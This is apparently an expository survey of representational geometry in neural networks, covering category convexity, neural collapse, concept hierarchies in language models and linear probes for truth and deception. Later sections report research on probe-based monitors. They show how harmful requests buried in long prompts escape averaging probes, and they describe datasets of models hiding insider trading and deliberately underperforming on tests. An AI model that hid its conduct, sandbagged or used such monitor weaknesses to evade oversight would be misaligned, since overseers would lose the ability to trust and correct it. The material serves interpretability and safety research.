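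A category's convexity before fine-tuning has a real but weak correlation with its accuracy afterwards. Across all the data types, the correlation was 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean score, each with an uncertainty of 0.06. Even the higher figure accounts for only about 6% of the variation in accuracy. The 69% for wrist movements is based on only four categories. An easily recognised category might also have both high convexity and high accuracy without convexity helping the network to learn it. In *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), a university news article on the journal version, the study's leader, Lars Kai Hansen, suggests that convexity might be a useful indicator of how well a model can learn a particular task, though a correlation this weak would make it a rough one. In a follow-up on vision transformers, *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment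 in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found that convexity also correlates with how closely a network's representations match human behaviour.

### Why the last layer is always convex

The Euclidean score of the last hidden layer is 100% in every network that ends in a linear layer and softmax, even an untrained one. Each logit is a linear function of the last hidden layer's activations, so at any point between two activation points it is a weighted average of its values at the two ends, with the same weights for every logit. If category k has the highest logit at both ends, it therefore has the highest logit everywhere between them. A high score is thus evidence about training only in earlier layers. In the input space, before any layer is applied, mixtures of several photographs with the same label usually did not keep that label.

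The graph score can be below 100% even in the last layer. A convex region may contain two groups of activations that are far apart, and the shortest path between them may pass through inputs of another category.

The region is also much larger than the clusters inside it. With ten categories and 512 activations, nine flat cuts bound each region, which is too few to close it off in a space with 512 axes. Each region therefore extends infinitely, although the network may never produce activations in most of it.

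### Neural collapse

Engineers often continue training after a network has classified every training example correctly, because the loss can still fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that four things happen to the last hidden layer during this phase:

1. The activations of all the training examples in a category converge to the category's mean.
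2. The category means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart in angle, with the widest angle possible.
3. The last layer's weights for each category line up with that category's mean.
4. The network's label becomes the category with the nearest mean.

For C categories, the cosine of the angle between any two category means approaches −1/(C − 1). This corresponds to an angle of 120 degrees for three categories, 96.4 degrees for ten, and just over 90 degrees for a thousand.

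The fourth change follows from the second and third if the categories have equal offsets. With h and the means measured from the overall mean, the squared distance from h to a mean μ_c is

‖h‖² + ‖μ_c‖² − 2h·μ_c.

The first term is the same for every category, and so is the second once the means have equal length. The nearest mean is then the one with the largest product h·μ_c. Once the weights point along the means, its category also has the highest logit. So late in training, the last layer becomes a prototype classifier of the kind in the convexity proof, although nobody programmed it to store prototypes.

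Papyan and colleagues observed this in 480 networks from three families, trained on seven image collections, including ImageNet. During the same phase, the networks became more accurate on new images and more resistant to adversarial changes, and the researchers counted both improvements among the benefits of collapse.

Later work has made that interpretation doubtful. When Hui and colleagues repeated the measurements with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the ratio of spread within categories to spread between them collapsed for the training images but not for the test images. Full collapse on test images would be implausible anyway, because a network that mapped every new image to the point for its most probable category would have learned the Bayes classifier, even if it had been trained on only ten examples.

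Collapse on the training set is neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy on new images. A network could map its training images to perfect clusters and still label new images at random. Networks that see each example at most once, as some large models do, can perform just as well without collapsing. Hui and colleagues also found that larger training sets led to less collapse on training images and more on test images. They conclude that collapse mainly describes how training fits a network to its examples.

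The effect of collapse on unfamiliar inputs depends on the task. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) compared the layers of a VGG network trained on 100 ImageNet categories, using four sets of images from other categories. To test how well each layer supported learning these new categories, they trained a new classifier on the layer's activations with labelled images. Layers with stronger collapse were better for detecting unfamiliar images (correlation 0.77) but worse for learning the new categories (−0.60).

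Tight clusters leave more empty space in which unfamiliar inputs can stand out. But collapse also removes differences that don't matter for the original labels and may matter for a new task. If a network maps all dogs to one point, no classifier can use that layer to tell the breeds apart. Harun and colleagues therefore use earlier layers for learning new categories and an added later layer for detecting unfamiliar inputs. During training, they prevent collapse in the earlier layers by pushing nearby activations apart, and encourage it in the later one.

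### Predicting poor results on new categories

If too much compression harms learning on new categories, measurements on familiar images might give a warning in advance. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, tested this idea in work presented at the ICLR conference. They project the activations onto randomly chosen directions and find the smallest number of directions, N, at which flat cuts still separate the categories at least half the time. For P categories,

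N = P·D / (Ψ·(1 + 1/R²)).

The effective dimension D reflects how many directions a category's activations vary in, counting mainly the points that matter for separating categories. R is the typical spread of a category relative to the distance of its centre. The utility Ψ, between 0 and 1, falls when a network compresses its categories inefficiently. With two categories, D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N is about 11. Halving D would halve N, so a low dimension makes the familiar categories easier to separate.

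The researchers trained networks of five designs on CIFAR-10 with many settings. All had a training accuracy above 99% and a test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's activations to recognise the categories of CIFAR-100. In the main comparison of the five designs, accuracy on CIFAR-100 correlated at 0.68 to 0.95 with the effective dimension measured on CIFAR-10, but at only 0.12 to 0.76 with accuracy on CIFAR-10. Networks with a lower dimension and utility did worse on the new categories.

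A harder test used published ImageNet networks that come in an older version and a newer, more accurate one. For 14 designs, dimension and utility both predicted that the same version would transfer better. Across nine new image collections, this prediction was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in 37%.

Always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%, so the 73% is only a modest improvement. The geometry favoured the older version for 13 of the 14 designs. The method was right in only 5 of 18 comparisons for the two largest vision transformers. The CIFAR experiments are stronger evidence because they compare many networks of the same design.

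The warning applies only to new categories. For noisy or pixelated images of familiar categories, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not always a reliable one. Untrained networks also have a high dimension, so a high dimension isn't good in itself. The result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that robust networks have category regions of fewer dimensions, because that finding concerns the input space.

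### Categories and subcategories in language models

If the angles between all categories are equal, they can't show that a robin is more like a sparrow than like a truck. But language models, whose vocabulary contains thousands of related concepts, arrange them by their level in a hierarchy. Park and colleagues reported this in 2025 for the unembedding layer, which holds one vector for each token and uses it to score how likely that token is to come next. They started from the idea that moving the activations along a concept's direction should make the model more likely to express that concept without affecting unrelated ones.

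This idea implies that the difference between two subcategories is at right angles to the vector for the broader category. Suppose the vector for "animal" is (1, 0), "bird" is (1, 1) and "fish" is (1, −1). The step from fish to bird is (0, 2), which is at right angles to "animal", so an input can change from fish to bird without becoming more or less of an animal. Park and colleagues found approximately this arrangement, but their method works only for concepts that are a single token.

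Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, extended the study to longer names and to the middle layers of four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each level of the hierarchy, they fitted a linear formula that relates the activations for a concept, such as Osaka, to those for the broader one, such as Japan. The formula gives each broader concept a direction, and the predicted broader concept is the one whose direction best matches the activations. They tested the formulas on parts of the hierarchy they hadn't used for fitting. In geography, for example, they fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

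With Llama 3.1 8B, the method predicted the correct parent for 93% of organisations, 89% of people, 72% of organisms, 68% of places and 52% of research topics. These figures cover only relations that the model had already answered correctly in a quiz. Some errors affected a single level, as when the method placed dolphins correctly among the cetaceans but then put them under fish, or placed the Chinese city of Leping in India but correctly in Asia. The information occupied about 150 to 250 of several thousand dimensions. Different subjects, such as places and organisms, used different dimensions but had similar internal arrangements.

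Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simple explanation for such arrangements. Related words tend to appear near each other in text. To measure this, they compare the probability P_ij that words i and j occur together with the probability P_i·P_j expected by chance:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i·P_j)).

They then count the steps, d, between words in WordNet, a database that links each noun to a more general one. On average, M falls roughly exponentially with d. For a small family tree of organisms, they use the curve 1.967·e^(−1.235d), which gives 0.17 for bird and fish (two steps apart, through "animal") and 0.014 for bird and flower (four steps apart).

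These values are enough to produce levels. Word2vec, an older method for turning words into vectors, in effect finds the directions that account for most of M. With only the words flower, tree, bird and fish, the direction that separates plants from animals has a strength of

1.967 + 0.17 − 2 × 0.014 = 2.11,

while the direction that separates bird from fish has a strength of 1.967 − 0.17 = 1.80. The broad division is stronger, so it comes first. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for any symmetrical binary tree in which M is positive and falls with distance. They found the predicted pattern in word2vec and in the unembedding layer of Gemma 2B, a small language model.

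The arrangement therefore doesn't require a special mechanism for hierarchies. But a model can use structure that came from word statistics. When Sakata and colleagues subtracted one parent's direction from the activations and added another's, Llama 3.1 8B preferred the new parent in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the subject.

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) found that different models arrange concepts similarly, and that word co-occurrence alone can't account for the similarity. It also studied how context moves a word's activations in 23 models, by placing about 1,000 words in a neutral phrase and in phrases that stressed, for example, a word's category or the feelings it evokes. The most common direction of movement accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation in the shifts. Concrete words moved in more consistent directions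 than abstract ones. A concept in a language model is therefore better described as a cloud of points than as a single point, and context determines where in the cloud a particular use falls.

### A category with a fractal boundary

The essay *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* describes categories as clusters in a space of all possible things. Robins and sparrows lie near the dense centre of the bird cluster, and penguins lie further out. In the essay, clusters have blurred edges and simple definitions have exceptions. Even a category with an exact definition can have a boundary far more complicated than the edge of a cluster.

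The equation z³ = 1 has three solutions, or roots, among the complex numbers, which correspond to points in a plane. The roots are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Newton's method looks for a root by starting at some point z and repeatedly replacing it with

z − (z³ − 1) / (3z²).

Almost every starting point leads to one of the three roots, so the method sorts the plane into three categories. Around each root is a large area in which every starting point leads to that root. Elsewhere, tiny differences matter:

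| Starting point | After one step | After two steps (rounded) | Root reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.80, 0.01) | (−0.013, 0.020) | (−250, 550) | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| (−0.80, 0) | (−0.0125, 0) | (2,100, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (−0.80, −0.01) | (−0.013, −0.020) | (−250, −550) | (−0.5, −0.87) |

The first step takes all three points close to zero, where the formula divides by a very small number, so the second step sends them far away in different directions. The same thing happens around each of the infinitely many points that the method eventually sends to zero, and ever smaller copies of the pattern surround them. The boundary is a fractal, and all three categories meet at every point on it.

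A ReLU network can't reproduce this boundary exactly, because the network's own boundary is made of finitely many flat pieces. The network could still have a very low error rate, since the fine detail covers so little area that few test points would fall there. We don't know whether any everyday category has such a boundary.

The problem could still look simple in the hidden layers. Suppose each group of layers approximated one step of Newton's method. After enough steps, nearly all starting points would lie in three tight clusters around the roots, at equal distances from the centre and 120 degrees apart. If the last layer's weights pointed toward the roots, that layer would label each point by its nearest root, and each category would occupy a convex third of the plane. All four parts of neural collapse would hold almost exactly, but the boundary between categories of starting points would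 remain as intricate as the number of steps allowed.

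## Reading a category from hidden activations with probes

A language model that processes the sentence "Paris is in Japan" predicts the next word without outputting whether the sentence is true. Its hidden activations may still differ between true and false sentences. Researchers look for such differences with a probe, a small classifier that takes a layer's activations as input. A linear probe divides activation space with a flat decision boundary of its own, and it can misclassify inputs unlike those it was trained on.

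### Fitting a linear probe

1. Feed examples to the network and record each one's activation vector h at a chosen layer. For a sentence, this is often the vector at the last token, which can draw on all the earlier ones.
2. Label the examples, for instance as true or false.
3. Choose weights w and an offset b so that w·h + b is positive for true examples and negative for false ones.
4. For a new example, compute w·h + b and read the sign.

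Probing doesn't change the network. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) traces the method to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who used it to predict object categories from the hidden layers of two image networks.

There are two common ways to choose w. Logistic regression finds the w that minimises the cross-entropy loss by gradient descent. The other method sets w to the difference of class means, μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the average activation vector of the true examples and μ₋ is that of the false ones.

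Taking the difference between class means and training a logistic regression can give different probe directions. Suppose that truth adds (1, 0) to a sentence's activations and falsehood adds (−1, 0), while formal wording adds (2, 2) and informal wording adds (−2, −2). If each class is half formal and half informal, the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference is (2, 0). Logistic regression moves toward the direction (1, −1), which leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

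| Sentence | Activations | Score with (2, 0) | Score with (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, formal | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| True, informal | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| False, formal | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| False, informal | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The difference of means, (2, 0), misclassifies two of the four sentences because wording affects its score. The direction (1, −1) cancels the effect of wording and classifies all four correctly. But adding (2, 0) to the activations of a false sentence gives exactly those of the matching true one, while adding (1, −1) to the activations of the false formal sentence gives (2, 1), which changes its truth but also halves its formality. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses a similar example to argue that logistic regression can miss the direction along which a network represents a concept.

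### What a successful probe shows

People have used successful probes to support three different claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The activations contain the information | Accuracy on held-out examples well above the same kind of probe's accuracy on a control task |
| The network stores it along a direction | One direction that works across topics and forms of input |
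| The network uses it | A predictable change in the output when researchers change the activations along that direction |

A probe's accuracy on its training examples is almost no evidence that the network represents the category. With a typical 4,096 activations and about 1,100 sentences, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, including random ones. Even success on held-out examples may come from the probe's own learning. For example, a probe that predicts whether a word is a noun could memorise which words are nouns, if the activations identify the word.

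In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network can't have learned random labels beforehand, so success on the control task must come from the probe memorising them. A large gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task is better evidence that the network represents the category than high accuracy alone. But the probe may still be detecting a feature that usually accompanies the category, since such a feature can predict the real labels and be useless for the random ones.

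A network's activations can also contain information that the network doesn't use. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares a probe to someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. That person can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or act on them.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

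In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using about 6,000 statements on six topics, including animals, cities and inventions. The probes were small networks with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, so their boundaries could be curved. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell took activations from five layers of two language models, trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

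Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers, and added a seventh dataset on capitals. Accuracy on the topic left out ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 97% for capitals, a dataset that overlaps heavily with the one on cities. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept the most accurate of ten probes in each case.

They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last column, the training data also included the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies.

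| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts after wider training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 60 (last) | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would give about 50%. A score of 37% means the probes tended to give the wrong answer, which suggests that they had learned something related to truth in plain statements but not in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest it could be how closely the things in a sentence are associated.

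| Sentence | Correct label | City and country closely associated? | Answer of a probe for association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | Yes | True |
| Paris is in Japan | False | No | False |
| Paris is not in France | False | Yes | True |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | No | False |

The first two sentences can't show whether a probe tracks truth or association, just as the pictures of stars and moons couldn't separate shape from position. Adding negated sentences distinguishes truth from association but doesn't rule out other possibilities. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that researchers can only train probes on statements they can confidently label true or false. A probe could therefore track "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to check online" and still score well on every test the researchers could build.

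Training a probe without labels doesn't solve the problem. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a probe that trains on pairs of a statement and its negation, with no information about which is true, and learns to give the two confident probabilities that add up to 1. A probe that detects only the word "not" can do this perfectly. In Levinstein and Herrmann's version, the probe on the last layer gave plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, but labeled only 55% of statements correctly.

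### A general direction and one that reverses

Marks and Tegmark replied with simpler data and linear probes on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They trained the probes on statements together with their opposites, for example "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", or "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". A correlate of truth, such as association, then gives the right answer on one half of the data and the wrong answer on the other. The resulting probes generalised better, especially in the larger models. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words.

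They also tested whether the probes were detecting how likely a text was. For plain statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to the statement. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is a likely next word after "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements where the correlation was negative, so the truth probes must have used something else.

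Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe the activations of a statement with a formula that makes the failure on negations easy to see:

h ≈ μ + τ·g + τ·p·q.

Here μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and form. The number τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction g always points from false to true, while q points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones.

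For plain statements, the difference between the true and false means is proportional to g + q. On a negated statement, measured from its average, a probe with these weights gives the score

τ·(g + q)·(g − q) = τ·(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²).

Suppose true plain statements have activation g + q, true negated statements have g − q, and false statements of each kind have the opposite activation. A difference-of-means probe trained only on plain statements then scores an activation by its dot product with g + q. If g is longer than q, the probe also works on negated statements. If q is longer, the probe gets every negated statement wrong. With g = (1, 0) and q = (0, 2), for example, a true plain statement scores 5 and a true negated one scores −3. If g and q are equally long, the score carries no information about negated statements. Training on equal numbers of both kinds removes q from the difference of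 means and leaves g.

The balance between g and q changes from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explained in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. At layer 7, q explained about 38% and g about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a similar model, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, g dominated.

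A probe trained on plain statements about cities behaved as the formula predicts. In layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so false statements nearly always scored higher than true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negations well. Depth alone doesn't guarantee success, since Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in the last layers of their model, although they used a different model and nonlinear probes.

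Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose a reason a general truth direction might form. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, telling true from false helps a model predict the text that follows. They trained a one-layer toy model on such data. It memorised individual facts within a few steps, but a linear probe could separate its activations for true and false statements only much later in training.

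Bürger and colleagues built a probe that estimates g and q separately. On data similar to the training set but about new topics, it was 93.9% accurate, about the same as logistic regression at 94.6%. They then tested both methods on a new form of input, role-play in which LLaMA3-8B sometimes had a reason to lie, for example as an estate agent selling a house with termites. On 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, the new probe was 93.8% accurate and logistic regression 79%. The role-play test was small, and one researcher sorted the replies by hand.

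The activations also contain information about truth outside the directions g and q. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. That probe failed on other topics, so it had found features that correlate with truth only in statements about cities.

### Probing compared with steering

To test whether a network uses a direction, Marks and Tegmark added it to the activations of false statements. The model then had to complete a prompt that asked whether the statement was true or false. They scaled the direction so that, by the probe's own measure, it turned an average false statement into an average true one. The size of the effect was

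(D_changed − D_false) / (D_true − D_false),

where D is the average probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". A value of 0 means that the change had no effect, and 1 means that the model treated false statements just like true ones. The table gives results for statements about Spanish words, which none of the probes had trained on.

| Training data | 13B model, logistic regression | 13B model, difference of means | 70B model, logistic regression | 70B model, difference of means |
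|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The difference of means had the larger effect in every row, although the truth probes had classified these statements about equally well. In the last row, a direction derived from the likelihood of text, without truth labels, worked nearly as well as the truth directions. Likelihood and truth have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so this experiment alone can't show whether the model was using likelihood or truth.

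Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions,

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where Σ describes how the activations vary within each class, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number the researchers choose. In the example with formal and informal sentences, this direction is proportional to (4 + λ, −4). It is close to (1, −1) for a small λ and close to (1, 0) for a large one. The researchers adjusted the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

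In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best directions for detecting truthfulness or sentiment had a fairly small λ and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. The best directions for steering (adding a direction to the activations to change the output) were closer to the difference of means. The best probe for truthfulness had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. The best directions for detection and steering differed in this way in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

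A probe can read a signal that barely affects the next word. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) split the computation of Gemma-2-2B into many small features and removed those that contributed to a probe's score but not to the model's next word. For toxicity, the average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the next word never changed. For truthfulness, the score fell only from 41.9 to 29.8, and the next word changed in 25% of cases, so the computations behind the probe's score and the next word overlap more than they do for toxicity. The test covers only the next word, so the removed features could still influence later words.

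### Transfer to long inputs and other behaviours

Companies want to monitor their models with probes because probes use activations the model already produces and so need very little extra computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data for most probes contained only short requests and conversations of several turns. The tests included prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of ordinary computer code.

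The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 5 and each of 900,000 tokens of code scores −1. The request alone averages 5, but adding the code lowers the average to about −0.999. An attention probe instead learns how much weight to give each token. Another version applies such weights within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result.

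| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks over several turns missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

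Training on long prompts took 22 times the resources of training on short ones, and the window method performed almost as well without it. Keeping only the highest scores can cause false alarms on longer texts, because they contain more harmless tokens that might score high. One probe of this kind missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Attacks spread over several turns remained difficult to detect even though the training data included some, partly because the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set the thresholds.

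Bajwa and Poesio compared five linear probes on three behaviours of Llama-3.1-8B: deception (misleading the user), sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), and high-stakes conversations (those in which mistakes could have serious consequences). The table gives the AUROC of the best probe on each dataset.

| Behaviour | New data | Held-out training data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Scenarios with identical honest and deceptive answers | 1.000 | 0.992 |
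| Deception | Role-play with different honest and deceptive answers | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| High stakes | Real conversations instead of single artificial requests | 0.996 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | Claims about arithmetic instead of cities, companies and translations | 0.976 | 0.879 |

The deception probes were trained on pairs in which the model's words were identical and only the instruction to be honest or deceptive differed. They transferred almost perfectly to scenarios built the same way but poorly to role-play, where the answers themselves differed. Their near-perfect score on held-out training data did not reveal this gap in transfer.

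On new data, logistic regression probes detected deception and high stakes best, while difference-of-means probes detected sycophancy best. In the sycophancy data, a truthful and a sycophantic reply differ mostly in their last word, so probes that read only the last token had an advantage over probes that averaged over the whole reply. Every reply in this data that agrees with the user also repeats the user's claim, and Bajwa and Poesio didn't check whether the probes were detecting repetition rather than sycophancy.

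Earlier studies of a model with 70 billion parameters reported an AUROC of 0.964 on the same role-play data and about 0.96 on the high-stakes conversations. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the gap mainly to model size. But they also cite a direct comparison in which a high-stakes probe scored 0.887 on a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.916 on one with 70 billion, so other differences between the studies probably contribute too.

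### A poor boundary or changed activations

A probe can fail on new inputs because its boundary is poorly placed, even though another boundary would have separated the categories on both old and new inputs. It can also fail because, in the activations for the new inputs, the categories differ along another direction or can't be separated at all.

Training a new probe on labelled examples of the new inputs shows whether a flat boundary can still separate the categories. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) did this for three deception datasets after training a probe on role-play. Poulis and colleagues did it for statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list.

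| New inputs | AUROC of the original probe | AUROC of a probe trained on the new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that hide insider trading | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Denials of insider trading when asked directly | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Deliberately poor answers on a test | 0.606 | 0.869 |
| Counting in a list of five cities, after training on two | 0.57 | 0.82 |

The information was therefore present in all four cases. Similarly, adding long prompts to the training data of the attention probe for Gemini cut the share of missed attacks from 88% to 1.3%. But the new probe may use a different direction, or even a shortcut specific to the new data, so this test can't rule out a change in the activations.

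A stronger test is whether one boundary works on both old and new inputs. A single probe can fit both sets even if they share no truth direction. For example, if truth lies along (1, 0) in the old inputs and (0, 1) in the new ones, the weights (1, 1) classify both correctly even though the two directions are orthogonal. The joint probe should therefore also work on a third kind of input. The probes trained on plain and negated statements do, since they also work on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations.

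Yoo and Skapars tested for a shared boundary by restricting the directions a probe could use. They found the 100 perpendicular directions along which the role-play activations varied most, then searched for a small subset on which a probe would transfer well. They trained the probe only on the role-play data, but used labelled examples from the new dataset to choose the directions. With 8 to 15 directions, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to about 0.93 on the insider-trading reports and from 0.606 to about 0.83 on the deliberately poor answers. A boundary that worked on both datasets therefore existed, but ordinary training had not found it.

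That search needs labels from the new data, which a monitoring system wouldn't have. As a substitute, the researchers had a language model describe each direction from examples and rate how well it should generalise. Using the 19 highest-rated directions gave 0.881 on the reports but only 0.662 on the poor answers. All these results come from one layer of one model.

Researchers can test whether the activations changed by keeping a statement the same and altering only the text around it. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple statements about cities, the new probe's direction was almost at right angles to the old probe's in early and middle layers, and the old probe's AUROC fell sharply at some layers. The statements and labels were identical, so the prompt must have changed the activations. The result held in the relevant layers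 when both prompts ended in the same punctuation mark.

For equations with three operations, even a new linear probe trained on them did little better than chance at that layer and token, with an AUROC of 0.59 when the prompt asked about correctness. The information could be elsewhere in the network or in a form that a linear probe can't read. Poulis and colleagues didn't examine the model's own answers, so they can't rule out that the model failed to compute which equations were correct.

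## Locating the boundary between two concepts inside a network

A linear probe can find only flat boundaries, and researchers usually justify this restriction with the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022, it states that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) puts it as a sum,

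h = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n,

where h is the activation vector and each c is the vector of one concept in the input.

If this is right, a flat boundary should separate inputs with a concept from inputs without it. Suppose "red" adds (1, 0) to the activations and "round" adds (1, 1). The weights (1, −1) give red things a score of 1 and all others a score of 0, because they cancel the effect of roundness, as the truth probe cancelled the effect of formal wording. The boundary is the straight line where the score is 0.5, and its normal, the vector (1, −1), is at right angles to it at every point.

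A layer may represent more concepts than it has units, which researchers call superposition. In that case, no set of weights can exactly cancel all the other concepts, so a flat boundary works only if the remaining interference is small.

### How well the hypothesis holds

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples refute the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the features the hypothesis covers.

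The oldest evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". How often this pattern holds depends on the words tested. GloVe vectors solved 75% of such analogies in an early test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. Stronger evidence comes from changing activations. When researchers at Anthropic increased the activation of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's answers shifted to the topic of the bridge.

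Whether a boundary looks flat can also depend on how people name the categories. Neel Nanda and colleagues probed a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces were 62% to 75% accurate, but probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. The colour of a piece depends on both whose piece it is and whose turn it is, and a single flat boundary can't capture that combination.

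Lee and colleagues therefore argue that each claim should name the model, the layer, the feature and the data, and should state whether the network uses the feature or only contains it. They also point out that the main proofs cover only the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and that nobody has fully explained why.

### From a classifier's normal to the gap between two concepts

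In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector, which is perpendicular to a linear probe's boundary between examples with a concept and examples without it. When the two groups are far apart, many flat boundaries can separate them, so the vector's direction can change a lot without causing errors.

Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, proposes a direction that depends more closely on the place where two concepts meet:

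1. Match each activation of one concept with the nearest activation of the other, in both directions.
2. Keep a match only if the activation it started from is itself the nearest neighbour of some activation of the other concept. This removes activations deep inside a cluster.
3. For each remaining pair, divide the difference between its two activations by its length. The result is a local normal.
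4. Search for the one vector that is most similar to all the local normals.

For example, suppose the target concept has activations (2, 0), (9, 0) and (3, 14), and the other concept has activations (0, 0) and (0, 10). The method pairs (2, 0) with (0, 0) and (3, 14) with (0, 10). It drops (9, 0), which isn't the nearest neighbour of either activation of the other concept. The local normals are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the concept boundary vector points along (2, 1), at the same angle to both normals.

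Walker compared boundary vectors with concept activation vectors in a small network trained on MNIST, treating each digit as a concept and using a layer with 64 activations. The first test measured how fast a digit's logit changes as the activations move along each vector. In almost all cases, the boundary vector raised the target digit's logit more and lowered the other digit's logit more than the concept activation vector did. This measure grows with the length of the vector, so it compares directions fairly only if the lengths are equal. In a second test that doesn't depend on length, turning a 0 into a 2 took a smaller change along the boundary vector than along the concept activation vector. This advantage held across the whole cluster of zeros, not only for those near the boundary.

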